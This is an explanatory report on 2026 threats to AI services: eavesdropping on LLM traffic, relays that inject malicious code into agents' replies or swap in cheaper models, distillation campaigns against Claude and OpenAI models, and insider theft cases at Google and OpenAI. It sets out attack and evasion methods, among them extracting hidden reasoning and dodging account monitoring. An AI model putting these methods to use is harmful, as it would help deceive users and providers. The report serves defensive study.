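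*A Large-Scale Benchmark and Risk Assessment of Traffic Analysis Attacks* (Pouryousef, Lopez and colleagues, September 2026) extended this work. The researchers recorded 60,000 exchanges with ten small open models and identified the model from its traffic 97.7% of the time. From the response traffic alone, they also identified which of six kinds of task a new question belonged to 67% of the time, compared with 17% for guessing. When several AI agents worked on a job together, watching just one of them revealed which of ten types of job it was at least two-thirds of the time. But the researchers ran the models on their own server, and the classifier only had to pick from a fixed list of known options. The benchmark doesn't show how well the 2025 fixes hold up on commercial services.

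### Intermediaries that can change the answer

An eavesdropper can only watch, but a relay can also change queries and answers. A relay, also known as a router or reseller, is a service that passes a user's queries on to an AI company. The user's encrypted connection ends at the relay, which opens a second one to the model. As *The Proxy Knows Too Much* (2026) explains, the relay can read the whole exchange, and the user can't tell whether the answer they receive is the one the model gave.

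People use relays because they can be cheaper, accept more kinds of payment, or work in countries such as China, Russia and Iran, where OpenAI doesn't offer direct access. Many relays disclose little about who runs them. *Real Money, Fake Models* (Zhang, Jiang and colleagues, 2026) identified 17 unofficial services whose addresses appear in the code behind 187 academic papers. Individuals with no verifiable identity ran 15 of the services. A foreign intelligence service could set up a relay itself, and would then not need to recruit anyone at an AI company.

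The AI company's zero-retention promise doesn't help here because it doesn't cover a relay's own logs, as *Privacy Preference Controls for Agentic Systems* (2026) points out. The path may also include more than one relay. The same paper cites tests of 39 reseller endpoints in which some shared stored prompts further upstream, a sign that they had hidden suppliers in common.

The clearest evidence of tampering comes from Liu, Shou and colleagues (2026), in *Your Agent Is Mine*. They bought access to 28 paid relays, collected 400 free ones, and sent requests through them from AI agents, programs that carry out a model's instructions on the user's computer. Nine relays inserted malicious code into the replies. Seventeen used login details the researchers had planted as bait, and one stole cryptocurrency from a planted wallet. This kind of attack is much more serious against an agent, which may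 run a changed instruction before anyone reads it. *Where Is the Cost of Third-Party API Routers in Agentic Software Development?* (2026) reports that the attacks work especially well when a coding agent has the most freedom to act alone.

In a more recent test, *What the Middleman Delivers*, Wu, Zhao and colleagues (2026) sent harmless coding and setup questions through 20 relays selling GPT-6 Astra and Claude Opus 5, and confirmed no malicious insertion in 3,332 responses. This is compatible with the earlier study, in which about 2% of relays inserted code. At that rate, a sample of 20 would contain no such relay about two times in three. Wu and colleagues also chose services with public prices and ordinary card or PayPal payments, and their requests contained no passwords worth stealing.

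The researchers did find that four relays returned instructions for the user's software to carry out even though the request had forbidden them, but none did so when tested again. For identical requests, five relays reported between 4,200 and 60,000 more input tokens than the official service. A relay might be inflating the bill or adding hidden text to the query. Some hidden text is innocent, such as the standing instructions in a coding product, but the user cannot read it to check.

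None of these studies links a relay to a government. Theft and cheaper running costs are enough to explain what they found.

### Testing for a substituted model

A relay can also charge for an expensive model and run a cheap one. Zhang, Jiang and colleagues tested three of their 17 services closely. On medical exam questions, Google's Gemini 2.5 Flash scored 84% through the official service and about 37% through each of the three relays. The researchers also compared the style of the answers with a library of known models, and 11 of 24 endpoints did not match the model they advertised. A mismatch is good evidence of a substitution but not proof, because the method is probabilistic.

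Wu and colleagues asked 25 questions that the advertised model usually gets right and cheaper models usually get wrong, repeating each five times through both the relay and the official service. Seven of the ten cheap relays gave noticeably different results for at least one model, compared with two of the ten that charged the official price or more. In a sample this small, the difference could be due to chance (p = 0.07). At one cheap relay, "Claude Opus 5" got 41% right, while the real model got every question right.

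To find out which substitutions their test would miss, the researchers mixed real and substitute answers in known proportions. When Claude Haiku 4.5, a much weaker model, replaced Opus 5 in 10% of answers, the test detected the substitution 94% of the time. When GPT-6 Luna replaced its close relative GPT-6 Astra in a quarter of the answers, the test detected it only 4% of the time. Real detection rates are probably lower, because the researchers had picked the questions using the same substitute models.

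Substitution is harder to detect because honest services also change a model's answers through their own settings and default system prompts. *API-TAIL* (2026), a test from the company TokenRhythm Technologies, tries to distinguish these changes from substitution. It assumes that a change of settings shifts all the answers slightly, while occasional substitution produces a few that differ greatly from the advertised model's.

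All of these tests look for a relay that cheats its customers in general. A foreign agent might want to alter only the answers to one customer, or only those about one subject. Test queries from a researcher's account would then come back unaltered. This is plausible because two of the relays that Liu and colleagues examined held back their malicious code until certain conditions were met.

Hardware could offer stronger guarantees. Cai, Shi and colleagues (2025), in *Are You Getting What You Pay For?*, reviewed the statistical tests and suggested using sealed, verifiable memory to prove which model is running. *The Proxy Knows Too Much* proposes running the relay inside such memory, so that its operator can't read or change what passes through. Both approaches need the cooperation of the business that the user is trying to check. More simply, the AI company could sign each answer, which would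 expose any later change, though the relay could still read everything. According to Liu and colleagues, no provider enforced such a cryptographic check between the user and the model as of April 2026. Connecting directly to the AI company avoids the problem, but many people use relays because they have no direct access.

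## The 2026 distillation disclosures: copying a model through its answers

Relays also let AI developers in China buy answers from American models they can't access directly. In February 2026 Anthropic accused three of these developers, DeepSeek, Moonshot AI and MiniMax, of using resold access and fake accounts to train their own models on Claude's answers. Anthropic's *Detecting and preventing distillation attacks* (2026) reports more than 16 million exchanges in total through about 24,000 fraudulent accounts. Nobody has alleged that the developers had help from an insider or had access to Claude's weights.

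### How distillation works

Distillation means training one model, the student, on the answers of another, the teacher. The copier sends the teacher many questions, saves the answers and trains the student to produce the same text. For each token the teacher wrote, training adjusts the student's weights to make that token more likely. If x is the question and y₁ to yₙ are the tokens of the answer, the student minimises

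L = −(1/n) Σ log p(yₜ | x, y₁ … yₜ₋₁)

A token the student gave a 10% chance adds 2.3 to the sum, using natural logarithms, while a token it gave a 90% chance adds only 0.1. With enough examples, the student also gets better at questions nobody asked the teacher, because it has learned some of the teacher's way of working through a problem.

The student model keeps its own weights and improves mainly at what the copier asked about. A developer that collects only coding answers will learn little about how Claude reads a naval contract. Someone who stole the weights would get every ability, including ones they hadn't thought to test. Axios' *U.S. accuses China of "industrial-scale" campaigns to steal AI secrets* (2026) reports that Michael Kratsios, the White House science adviser, has argued that distilled abilities may not hold up over time.

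A teacher model can also provide scores for reinforcement learning, in which a student model attempts tasks and training reinforces the attempts that score well. Anthropic says DeepSeek got such scores by having Claude grade answers against a marking scheme. A student model also learns more from a worked solution than from an answer alone, and other prompts asked Claude to imagine the reasoning behind a finished answer and write it out step by step.

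### What Anthropic reported

| Developer | Exchanges | Abilities targeted | Evidence for attribution |
|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek | Over 150,000 | Reasoning, grading, and rewording politically sensitive queries to satisfy censors | Request metadata led to specific researchers |
| Moonshot AI | Over 3.4 million | Tool use, coding, data analysis, operating a computer, vision | Request metadata matched senior employees' public profiles |
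| MiniMax | Over 13 million | Coding by agents, tool use | Request metadata, infrastructure, and timing that fitted its public product plans |

Anthropic doesn't say how many of the 24,000 accounts each company used, except that Moonshot used "hundreds". Overall, the accounts averaged about 690 exchanges each, which a busy programmer could easily reach. Moonshot's accounts must have averaged more than 3,400.

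Anthropic caught MiniMax while it was still collecting answers. When Anthropic released a new model, MiniMax redirected nearly half its traffic to that model within 24 hours.

Anthropic says it is highly confident in all three attributions and that industry partners saw some of the same actors on their platforms. Someone could fake a name in an account's metadata, but it would be harder to fake the network addresses and timing as well. However, Anthropic hasn't published the underlying records, so outsiders can't check this evidence. The company also competes with the three developers and cites the campaigns to argue for export controls on chips. Even if the attributions are right, the number of exchanges doesn't show how much of any Chinese model's ability came from Claude.

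### Disclosures by OpenAI, Google and US agencies

OpenAI had made a similar accusation 11 days earlier. In a memo to the House of Representatives' committee on China, it said that accounts linked to DeepSeek employees had accessed its models through third-party routers that hid the source of the requests. The employees had also written code to collect answers automatically, according to a Reuters report in The News. At about the same time, Google disclosed a campaign of more than 100,000 requests against its Gemini models and blamed companies and researchers looking for a competitive edge (reported in The Decoder's *Google and OpenAI complain about distillation attacks that clone their AI models*).

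In September OpenAI described a more unusual campaign, which began in early July. The operators wanted the model's protected reasoning, the working that OpenAI withholds from users. In *Disrupting a coordinated model-distillation campaign*, OpenAI says they manipulated the model into reproducing this reasoning, without breaking encryption, getting into a database or gaining direct access to stored conversations. OpenAI linked part of the campaign to people associated with Moonshot, but CyberScoop's *OpenAI reveals ‘novel’ encryption bypass used in distillation attack* (2026) notes that OpenAI offered no hard evidence.

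The NSA, the FBI and the US cybersecurity agency CISA made the broadest accusation on 8 September 2026. Their advisory, *China-Based Artificial Intelligence Companies Conducting Industrial-Scale Distillation Campaigns*, adds Alibaba, StepFun and Z.AI to the three companies Anthropic had named and calls distillation the core of these companies' strategy. It says Moonshot used data from Claude Fable 5 to train its Kimi K3 model. *Chinese AI firms are siphoning capabilities from American models, CISA warns* (Pogorelec, 2026) reports that Z.AI had taken billions of tokens from GPT-5.5 and Claude Opus 4.8 by mid-2026. If so, distillation continued after the February disclosures.

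At least one detail in the advisory is wrong or unexplained. It says DeepSeek copied from several models between late 2024 and mid-2025, including GPT-5 and Claude Sonnet 4.5, which came out later. The agencies may have combined several periods into one.

They also say the campaigns took place "likely with Chinese government awareness". That is a much weaker claim than saying the government directed them, and the companies had their own obvious commercial motive. The advisory therefore doesn't establish that anyone was acting as a foreign agent.

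DeepSeek and its parent company did not immediately respond to Reuters in February. ABC News' *China hits back at US claims of 'malicious' AI distillation* (2026) reports that DeepSeek, Alibaba, Moonshot and Z.AI did not immediately respond to the Associated Press in September. A Chinese foreign ministry spokesperson urged the US to refrain from "unfounded accusations or smears", and China's commerce ministry said the claims lacked factual and legal grounds and called distillation a neutral, widely used technique (eSecurity Planet's *NSA, FBI, CISA Warn of Industrial-Scale AI Model Distillation Attacks* (2026)).

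### Finding the copiers among ordinary customers

A single distillation query can look harmless. Anthropic gives the example of a prompt that tells Claude to act as an expert data analyst and show its complete reasoning. The prompt becomes suspicious when hundreds of accounts send tens of thousands of variations of it, all targeting the same narrow ability.

To see that pattern, the company first has to work out which accounts belong together. DeepSeek's accounts shared payment methods and sent synchronised traffic, as if a program were dividing the work to stay under each account's limits. Anthropic also compared network addresses, although relays obscure these by spreading requests across Anthropic's API and several cloud platforms. The US agencies suggest looking for new accounts that immediately reach their maximum usage, and for individual subscriptions with the traffic of a large business.

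Each of these signs has innocent explanations. A university may pay for hundreds of accounts with one card and connect them all through one address. If the shipyard lawyer's firm ran 10,000 old contracts through Claude with the same instructions, its prompts would be nearly identical. Several signs together are much better evidence than any one of them.

Relays make the sorting harder still. One managed more than 20,000 fraudulent accounts at once and mixed distillation requests with those of unrelated customers. Banning its accounts would also cut off people who only wanted to use Claude. Just Security notes that new accounts replaced banned ones within hours. OpenAI now bans thousands or even tens of thousands of linked accounts a week, according to 新智元's *大规模封号来了！OpenAI开打反蒸馏战* (2026), a Chinese news report on the company's defences.

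### Why this monitoring needs access to queries

Payment records, network addresses and timing can link accounts without anyone reading a query. To distinguish a distiller from a busy law firm, an investigator usually also needs the text of the prompts. Software can do most of the comparison, but it needs readable text, and an investigator will sometimes have to look at what it flags. A company that wants to stop outsiders from copying its model therefore has a reason to inspect queries that its users would rather keep private.

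Sealed memory could ease the conflict, because a classifier inside it could score each query and release only the score. But a single query reveals little, so the system would also have to release something that lets the company compare prompts across accounts, such as a fingerprint that is similar for similar text. Those fingerprints would reveal which customers were asking about the same thing.

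A distiller also has reason to recruit someone on the detection team, who could reveal which signs had given its accounts away so that it could avoid repeating them. No such case is publicly known.

The agencies also advise companies to "subtly alter" their answers to suspected distillers, so that the student model learns from worse examples. A customer whom the company suspects by mistake would get worse answers without being told. An insider who could add names to the list of suspects could do this to a chosen customer on purpose, using a tool the company had built and approved. Most honest customers don't run the quality checks that, according to the advisory, distillers already use to catch altered answers.

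### How well the defences work

In October 2026 Anthropic said that, on early evidence, new methods had cut the amount of data distillers harvest by around 90% to 99% (*Strengthening our defenses against distillation attacks*). Even a 99% cut to a campaign the size of MiniMax's would leave 130,000 exchanges, nearly as many as Anthropic attributed to DeepSeek.

OpenAI has concentrated on hiding the model's reasoning. *Combatting adversarial distillation* describes how OpenAI trained copies of the same student model on either the teacher's exact reasoning or the summaries that users see. The students trained on the exact reasoning generally did better on cybersecurity tests. OpenAI then made the reasoning harder to extract. For instance, if a user edits an earlier message, the system discards the reasoning that followed, so the user can't ask the model to explain it under a new pretext. O'Shei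 (2026), in *OpenAI cuts reasoning trace leaks to block model distillation*, reports that in OpenAI's own tests, attempts to extract earlier reasoning succeeded 54.0% of the time against GPT-6 Astra and 0.2% against GPT-6.2 Astra. O'Shei objects that customers pay for this reasoning and need it to notice when an agent is going wrong.

Hiding a model's exact reasoning may not be enough to prevent copying. Javaheri, Panfilov and colleagues (2026) argue in *Distillation Defenses Easily Break After Reinforcement Learning* that a defence is likely to fail if the copier can reconstruct the reasoning approximately and then train the student model further.

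A copier can also avoid the developer's monitoring altogether by buying conversations other people have already had with the model. Martindale (2026), in *US frontier AI companies warn authorities over sophisticated distillation attacks*, considers this harder to stop than direct querying. A relay that keeps its customers' exchanges would be an obvious seller. The developer would see only ordinary use, and the customers might never learn that their queries had become training data.

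### Theft, breach of contract or competition

Google calls the campaign against Gemini intellectual property theft. It differs somewhat from stealing a file, because the developer still has its model and the copier has paid for at least some of the answers. US trade secret law permits reverse engineering but treats misrepresentation as an improper way to obtain a secret, so the use of fake identities would help a developer's case. The developer would still have to show that the copier obtained a secret. Reasoning that OpenAI deliberately hides is more likely to qualify than ordinary answers, which the company sells to the public.

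Breach of contract is the easiest claim to support. Anthropic says the accounts broke its terms of service and its ban on commercial access from China, and opening an account under a false name is hard to defend as a misunderstanding. An American company can ban an account in minutes, but it would find it much harder to collect damages from a developer in China.

One argument for calling the campaigns ordinary competition is that everyone in the industry distils. Anthropic describes the technique as legitimate and says developers routinely use it to make smaller versions of their own models. CyberScoop's *bipartisan bill would develop federal guidance for distillation attacks* (2026) notes that American AI companies also face lawsuits from authors, artists and news organisations who say the companies trained on their work without permission or payment. This weakens the companies' moral complaint,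 though it doesn't excuse the fake accounts. The public evidence fits a deliberate breach of contract, probably involving fraud, better than it fits theft.

### The government response

In a White House memo on 23 April 2026, Kratsios took up the companies' complaint and accused foreign entities, mainly in China, of deliberate campaigns to distil American models. The administration planned to share information with AI companies, help them coordinate their defences and explore ways to hold foreign actors accountable, according to ASIS International, an association of security professionals. China's embassy called the accusation "pure slander", PC Gamer reported. The State Department then sent a cable naming DeepSeek, Moonshot and MiniMax (TechRadar's *‘Extraction and distillation’*). In *U.S. Vows to Fight Distillation Attacks*, Uren (2026) doubted that the plan would frighten China's AI labs.

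The September advisory carried out part of that plan by describing what companies should look for. Its recommendations are voluntary. China has warned of countermeasures if the US tries to constrain Chinese AI models.

The Deterring American AI Model Theft Act (H.R. 8283) is the bill in Congress aimed most directly at distillation. It had not passed by mid-November, when Hansen (2026), in *The Case for Distillation Regulation in the AI Race*, urged lawmakers to adopt it and to sanction the Chinese developers involved. In October, Representatives Pat Harrigan, a Republican, and George Whitesides, a Democrat, put forward the AI Cyber Defense Act, which would have the federal standards agency NIST write voluntary guidance against distillation by entities from Russia, China, Iran and North Korea. NIST would first have to define a distillation attack in a way that leaves room for the normal sharing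 of open models.

Neither bill appears to have become law by early December 2026. Both will lapse if Congress doesn't pass them before its term ends on 3 January 2027, although their sponsors could reintroduce them.

Companies already share some information without a new law. Anthropic passes technical signs of distillation to other AI developers, cloud providers and the authorities, and OpenAI shares information through the Frontier Model Forum, an industry body. But The Slop News, a small news site, reports that companies hold back because they don't know how much antitrust rules allow them to tell competitors. The administration's 2025 AI Action Plan called for an information-sharing centre, partly to deal with distillation.

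## The Linwei Ding case: trade secrets taken from Google

Distillation copies some of what a model can do, but a developer still needs a supercomputer to train its own models. Linwei Ding, a software engineer at Google, copied more than 1,000 confidential files about how Google builds and runs its supercomputers. During the period when he was copying them, he looked for work in China and later for investors there. On 29 January 2026, a San Francisco jury convicted him on seven counts of stealing trade secrets and seven of economic espionage, which means stealing them to benefit a foreign government. In August, the judge threw out the espionage convictions because prosecutors had not proved that Ding intended or knew that China's government would benefit. The theft convictions stand, and Ding is appealing.

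### What Ding took

Ding joined Google in May 2019 and worked on software that helps graphics processors run efficiently in the company's data centres. The U.S. Department of Justice's *Superseding Indictment* (2025) sorts the stolen secrets into seven categories. They cover the design of Google's own AI chips (TPUs), the machines Google builds around the graphics processors it buys, the software that runs both, and a custom network card.

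These parts matter because a large model doesn't fit on one chip. Engineers split the work among thousands of chips, which have to keep exchanging results during training. If the network is slow or the software shares out the work badly, expensive chips sit idle.

None of the files contained model weights. Stolen weights give a thief one finished model, which newer ones will soon overtake, but someone who has 10,000 chips and knows how to run them as a cluster can train one model after another.

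Prosecutors and the defence disagreed about how much the documents alone would have helped Ding. Prosecutors said the documents let him "skip huge parts of the design process", according to Bloomberg Government's *Ex-Google Worker Guilty of Stealing AI Tech for Chinese Firm* (2026). Steve Novak, an expert for the defence, testified that it was very implausible that anyone could use them to replicate the system, or even parts of it. Neither claim was tested in practice, because Ding's start-up had three employees and was only a few months old when the FBI searched his home.

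Accounts of the case give very different page counts. Ding copied 1,255 documents totaling about 14,000 pages, but prosecutors claimed only 105 of them, totaling about 2,400 pages, as trade secrets.

### How the copying went unnoticed

A background check on Ding in 2019 would probably have found nothing. The Wire China, which reconstructed the case from the trial record, dates his first messages to a Chinese recruiter to August 2020. The recruiter put him in touch with six companies, without much success. One, Meituan, thought he had too little experience in graphics processor research. Then in May 2022 Ding had a call with Yuan Ye, chairman of Rongshu, a Beijing start-up looking for a chief technology officer. On 21 May Ding uploaded 129 files from Google's network to his personal Google account. Within about two months he had uploaded nearly 600.

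Access limits didn't stop Ding because his job required confidential material about Google's data centres. According to the indictment, Google restricted the secrets to employees whose duties related to them, but Ding's lawyers said that more than 160,000 employees and contractors could open many of the documents he copied. Tighter limits might have reduced what he could take, but he would still have needed some of the material for his work.

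Google also had software to catch confidential files leaving its network. Ding got around it by pasting text and screenshots into the Notes app on his work laptop, turning the notes into PDFs and uploading those. Matt Linton, a member of Google's security team, testified that this removed the authors' identifiers and the original folder name, which the software used to flag files.

The uploads appeared in Google's logs, but the company's software tracks about six million uploads and downloads a day, and nobody noticed Ding's at the time.

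Google's employment agreement bans outside work that competes with the company, but Ding accepted the job at Rongshu without reporting it. He spent October 2022 to March 2023 in China, where he met investors on Rongshu's behalf. Google automatically limits network access for staff who travel to China, but those limits couldn't protect files already in Ding's personal account.

In May 2023, after leaving Rongshu, Ding applied to MiraclePlus, a Beijing programme that funds and trains start-ups, with his own company, Zhisuan. Prosecutors say he filmed himself explaining Google's technology, passed it off as his own product and uploaded the video from his work computer. They also say he set up a fake email account for a Google vice-president and gave it as a reference. When MiraclePlus asked to speak to the vice-president, Ding downloaded a voice changer. It's unclear whether the call took place.

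Google's monitoring did not detect Ding's uploads until 2 December 2023, when he uploaded another 66 files. Some contained information about Google employees, which made the security team suspect that he planned to leave and poach colleagues. On 8 December an investigator, Bradley Fuller, questioned him by video at 9 a.m. California time. Ding was in China, where it was 1 a.m. Fuller noticed that the room was very dark and thought Ding wasn't in the office.

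An intern scanned Ding's badge at a Google building in California that same day, as he had asked her to do while he was away. She testified that colleagues often swiped badges for each other after Google began requiring staff to return to the office. Google has an alert that should go off when an employee's badge and login appear in different places, but The Wire China reports that Google failed to flag the mismatch.

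Ding told Fuller that he had copied the files as evidence of his own work and that he had no other job. Fuller had him sign a statement that he had deleted everything, then closed the case. This was probably Google's worst mistake, because the earlier uploads were already in its logs, and investigators found them when they searched Ding's network history three weeks later. In the meantime, Ding had downloaded the stolen files to his own computer. The U.S. Department of Justice's *Former Google Engineer Found Guilty Of Economic Espionage* dates the download to less than two weeks before he resigned on 26 December, so it came after he signed the statement.

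A tip from outside the company exposed him. In late December, someone told Google that Ding had presented himself as Zhisuan's chief executive at a MiraclePlus investor event in Beijing on 24 November. On one of his slides, he proposed to "replicate and upgrade" Google's computing platform. It isn't publicly known who sent the tip.

Google suspended Ding's network access within about an hour, but his laptop still worked the next morning. He used it to delete thousands of PDFs before Google locked it, but the laptop logged the deletions and the FBI later found the files in his personal account. Agents searched his home on 6 January 2024, the day before he was due to fly to Beijing on a one-way ticket.

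Nicholas Eftimiades, a former US defence official who tracks Chinese espionage cases, called Google's work on insider threats "horrific". The uploads were hard to detect with software, but Google could have checked a single employee's past records when it interviewed Ding, and it relied on his word instead.

### Theft and economic espionage

US law treats trade secret theft and economic espionage as separate crimes, although the same act can be both. The table compares the two types of charge against Ding, with the maximum penalty per count from Reuters' *Ex-Google engineer’s conviction for stealing AI secrets partially overturned* (2026).

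| | Theft of trade secrets (section 1832) | Economic espionage (section 1831) |
|---|---|---|
| Who is meant to benefit | Anyone other than the owner | A foreign government, or a body or agent working for it |
| What the thief must intend or know | Intends someone else to benefit economically, and intends or knows that the owner will suffer harm | Intends or knows that the foreign government, body or agent will benefit |
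| Maximum prison term | 10 years | 15 years |
| Maximum fine | $250,000 | $5 million |

An engineer who steals a chip design to sell to a private company in Beijing commits trade secret theft. If he intends to build the chip for a laboratory that the Chinese government controls, he may also be committing economic espionage.

A theft can be economic espionage even if no foreign government knows about it. In 2025 Ding's lawyers argued that the espionage law applies only if a foreign government sponsored or coordinated the theft. Judge Vince Chhabria rejected this because the law's text contains no such requirement, Courthouse News reported. So someone who has never spoken to a foreign official, and is not a foreign agent in the ordinary sense, could still commit economic espionage.

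### The defence's case

Ding's lawyers argued that the documents weren't trade secrets. The law protects a secret only if its owner takes reasonable measures to keep it, and the lawyers said Google had opened many of the documents to a huge number of people and labelled them inconsistently. Google could point to guards, badges, login checks, monitoring and signed confidentiality agreements. The jury deliberated for about three hours and convicted Ding on every count.

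Ding's lawyers also said that he took notes for his own use. He had done so since his first day at Google, and the same app held his summary of a self-help book. "He never used them, he never transferred them, he never tried to sell them," his lawyer Grant Fondo told the jury. Prosecutors offered no evidence that he had sent the documents to anyone.

This gap is important, but it isn't a defence to theft, since copying a secret with the required intent is enough. Ding also seems to have understood the rules. In August 2022 Yuan asked him whether Google's internal library was confidential. Ding replied that the documents were, but that knowledge was not once a person had left the job. That is roughly the law, which lets an engineer take his skills to a new employer but not the files.

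In June 2026 Chhabria refused to overturn the theft convictions. He found "overwhelming evidence" that Ding meant to benefit himself and Zhisuan when he uploaded the secrets, according to MLex's *Former Google engineer Ding loses bid for acquittal, new US trial* (2026).

### The evidence on the Chinese government

Prosecutors had evidence that Ding wanted to do business with the Chinese state. In November 2023 he met Lingang Group, a state-owned company in Shanghai, and reported that it would join in investing 10 million yuan (about $1.4 million) if the head of MiraclePlus took part. He also visited a government-backed technology park in Chongqing. His investor presentation cited national AI policies and listed Sugon, a state-owned supercomputer maker, as a prospective customer. He applied to a government talent programme in Shanghai, promising to help China match international computing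 capabilities. A Zhisuan memo from December described plans to sell to government agencies and universities.

All of this happened after the uploads ended in the spring of 2023. At a hearing on the espionage counts, Chhabria told prosecutors it was very hard to infer what Ding had intended in April from what he did in September or October (Courthouse News' *Judge skeptical of economic espionage charges in ex-Google engineer’s AI secrets case*). Prosecutor Casey Boome replied that a reasonable jury could find Ding had planned to work with the Chinese state as early as May 2022. But in 2022 he was still negotiating a job at Rongshu, a start-up whose investors included the payments company Ant Group.

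Ding's download to his own computer in December 2023 fitted the evidence much better, because by then he was courting state-owned customers. Prosecutors argued after the trial that the uploads and the download were one continuing crime. Chhabria said prosecutors had not presented the download to the jury as a separate theft. Fondo said they could have fixed this with "a few sentences" at trial.

A better-timed espionage charge might still have failed. Chhabria acquitted Ding of espionage on 20 August, writing that nothing at trial indicated that any of Ding's colleagues in China were affiliated with the government, or that Ding intended to give the secrets to anyone in the government. The evidence suggested only that by late 2023 "he developed an intent to make money off the Chinese government" (MLex's *Former Google engineer Ding acquitted of economic espionage by US judge* (2026)). Chhabria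 also called the scheme "ad hoc, disorganized and feeble", according to Law360's *Ex-Google Engineer Wins Partial Acquittal After IP Theft Trial*.

Before the trial, Chhabria had ruled that Zhisuan's plans for state-linked clients were enough for the espionage charges to go ahead, PYMNTS reported. The two rulings are compatible because prosecutors need much less to get a charge before a jury than to prove it beyond reasonable doubt. He also had misgivings early on, saying in April 2025 that he couldn't "shake the feeling" that prosecutors wouldn't have brought the case if it had involved a different country (Law360's *USA v. Ding*).

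The acquittal makes some official statements about the case out of date. The U.S. Department of Justice's *Former Google Engineer Found Guilty of Economic Espionage*, published the day after the verdict, quotes an FBI official who called it the first conviction for economic espionage involving AI, but that conviction has since been overturned. The Next Web's *Ex-Google engineer’s espionage convictions overturned, theft convictions stand* notes that prosecutors can appeal against an acquittal of this kind, but in August they had not said whether they would.

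Ding was an insider who stole secrets, but the public record doesn't show that he was a foreign agent. In the Twitter case, prosecutors had evidence that Abouammo received a watch and bank transfers from a Saudi prince's adviser. Ding's prosecutors had no comparable evidence linking his uploads to a Chinese official.

### The sentence and the sanctions

On 1 September 2026, Chhabria sentenced Ding to one day less than a year in prison, followed by two years of supervised release. Ding must also cover Google's losses of about $189,000 and pay a fine. Business Today (2026) gives the fine as $25,000, but *Former Google engineer sentenced to US prison for stealing AI trade secrets* (Miller, 2026) gives it as $2,500.

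On 19 October the State Department sanctioned five businesses connected to Ding: Zhisuan, MiraclePlus and three investment entities linked to MiraclePlus. Americans may no longer invest in them or buy significant amounts of their shares or bonds, according to China Money Network's *US Sanctions Five Chinese Entities Involved in Theft of Google Trade Secrets* (2026). China's government strongly objected (ABC News' *Beijing blasts US sanctions on 5 Chinese firms tied to ex-Google engineer* (2026)).

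The sanctions law covers foreigners who take part in or benefit from a significant theft of American trade secrets, so the State Department didn't need to prove a link to the Chinese government. MiraclePlus had bought a 7% stake in Zhisuan. If prosecutors are right about the video and the fake reference, Ding deceived MiraclePlus as well as Google.

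## The Alfozan case: a recorder hidden at OpenAI

Ding copied documents, but some of a company's most valuable secrets come up only in conversation. US prosecutors say that Abdulrahman Alfozan, a 35-year-old Saudi engineer at OpenAI, hid an audio recorder in a meeting room that the company's executives used. They have charged him with one count of intercepting oral communications, but not with espionage, theft of trade secrets or acting as a foreign agent. The case has not gone to trial.

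### The complaint

Alfozan joined OpenAI in July 2025 and worked on a product team, according to Law360's *Ex-OpenAI Engineer Charged With Bugging Conference Room*. *FBI says an OpenAI engineer used his wife's AI chatbot* (Gioino, 2026) cites an FBI agent's affidavit alleging that, in about mid-August 2026, he asked an AI assistant OpenAI provides to its staff which meeting rooms held six or more people and where external partners usually met. The recorder was later found in a room that only executives and their assistants could book. OpenAI's leaders used the room for meetings and to brief government officials and business partners.

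Between 24 and 30 September, someone used a chatbot account linked to Alfozan's wife to get help building a recorder. The user asked for continuous recording, live listening, an encrypted memory card, and a second and third unit. The FBI attributes the prompts to Alfozan partly because the account contained references to his own chatbot account and shared identifiers and network addresses with it. Most married couples share a network address at home, so the shared addresses are weak evidence. Prosecutors have not charged his wife.

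On 30 September OpenAI staff found a recorder hidden in toilet paper and plugged into a USB port on the back of the room's television. The company concluded that someone had installed it around 28 September, according to the US Department of Justice's *Saudi National Arrested for Installing Surreptitious Audio Recording Device at OpenAI* (2026). The room had no camera at the time, but cameras elsewhere in the office showed Alfozan near the room on ten days that month. On 28 September, the day someone compiled the recorder's software, he was there from 2:18 p.m. to 6:30 p.m.

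An engineer can have many reasons to be near a meeting room in his own office, so OpenAI's better evidence came from a camera it put in the room. On 5 October the camera filmed a man entering and checking behind the television. The FBI identifies him as Alfozan.

Alfozan left a bag in a printer room the same day. Security staff opened it, found his wallet, his identification and a second recorder of the same make, and removed the recorder. He collected the bag the next day and sent the company a list of things he said someone had stolen, which included a credit card, about $500 and a pair of sunglasses but not the recorder. The FBI arrested him on 9 October, and OpenAI fired him.

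OpenAI described the recorder as sophisticated and designed to evade detection. The hardware was a thumb-sized circuit board with a microphone and a memory card slot, from the Shenzhen company Seeed. Any sophistication was probably in the software, which a chatbot allegedly helped to write. An insider no longer needs an intelligence service to supply this kind of equipment, so investigators can infer little from the recorder about whether one was involved.

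It isn't clear whether this recorder captured anything. OpenAI copied the memory card, but nobody could recover or decrypt the files on it. The company and the Justice Department call the contents encrypted, but according to the affidavit they only "may have been". The uncertainty may not matter much for the charge, which covers attempting to intercept speech with a device as well as succeeding. The maximum sentence is five years.

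*FBI arrests OpenAI employee accused of placing recording device* (Tucker, 2026) reports that after the arrest OpenAI said it had no indications that Alfozan had inappropriately accessed or taken model weights, source code or customer data. This is reassuring about users' queries but less so about algorithmic insights, because people who discuss unpublished research in a meeting can reveal a good deal without anyone opening a file.

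### The recordings on his computer

In November, prosecutors made broader allegations, saying Alfozan's personal computer held hundreds of audio files. Dozens came from OpenAI meetings and conversations throughout September, and many of these may reveal trade secrets, according to the CNBC report excerpted in Slashdot's *Saudi National Charged In OpenAI Bugging To Be Released* (2026). At least one recording allegedly included representatives of a foreign government. Prosecutors quoted in Focal News' *Prosecutors Seek to Jail Saudi Engineer Accused of Bugging OpenAI HQ* (2026) said Alfozan had also used AI to transcribe some of the recordings and had sorted the transcripts by date and content.

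The recorder behind the television can't have made most of these recordings, because its software dates from 28 September and OpenAI found it two days later. Prosecutors say Alfozan did not attend many of the meetings he recorded, so if they are right, he probably had an earlier device or some other method. That would make OpenAI's quick discovery less impressive, since it would have missed the rest of the operation for up to four weeks.

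Prosecutors also say Alfozan uploaded files to Dropbox and photographed confidential files (Moon, 2026, *OpenAI employee who secretly recorded meetings allegedly affiliated with the Saudi government*). This doesn't necessarily contradict OpenAI's October statement, because a confidential file may contain no weights, code or customer data. But the statement predates these allegations and described only what the company knew at the time.

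### The alleged Saudi contacts

Prosecutors say Alfozan was in "frequent communication" with a member of the Saudi royal family, who repeatedly tried to recruit him to an AI venture in Saudi Arabia. Alfozan replied on WhatsApp that he wouldn't leave OpenAI until his stock had vested. ABC News' *Ex-OpenAI worker accused of bugging conference room planned to fly* (2026) reports that he was also exploring other jobs in Saudi Arabia. In May 2026 the royal told him that "Saudi needs you more then [sic] the US!", and Alfozan answered "100", apparently agreeing. Prosecutors say he was also in touch with the Saudi communications ministry.

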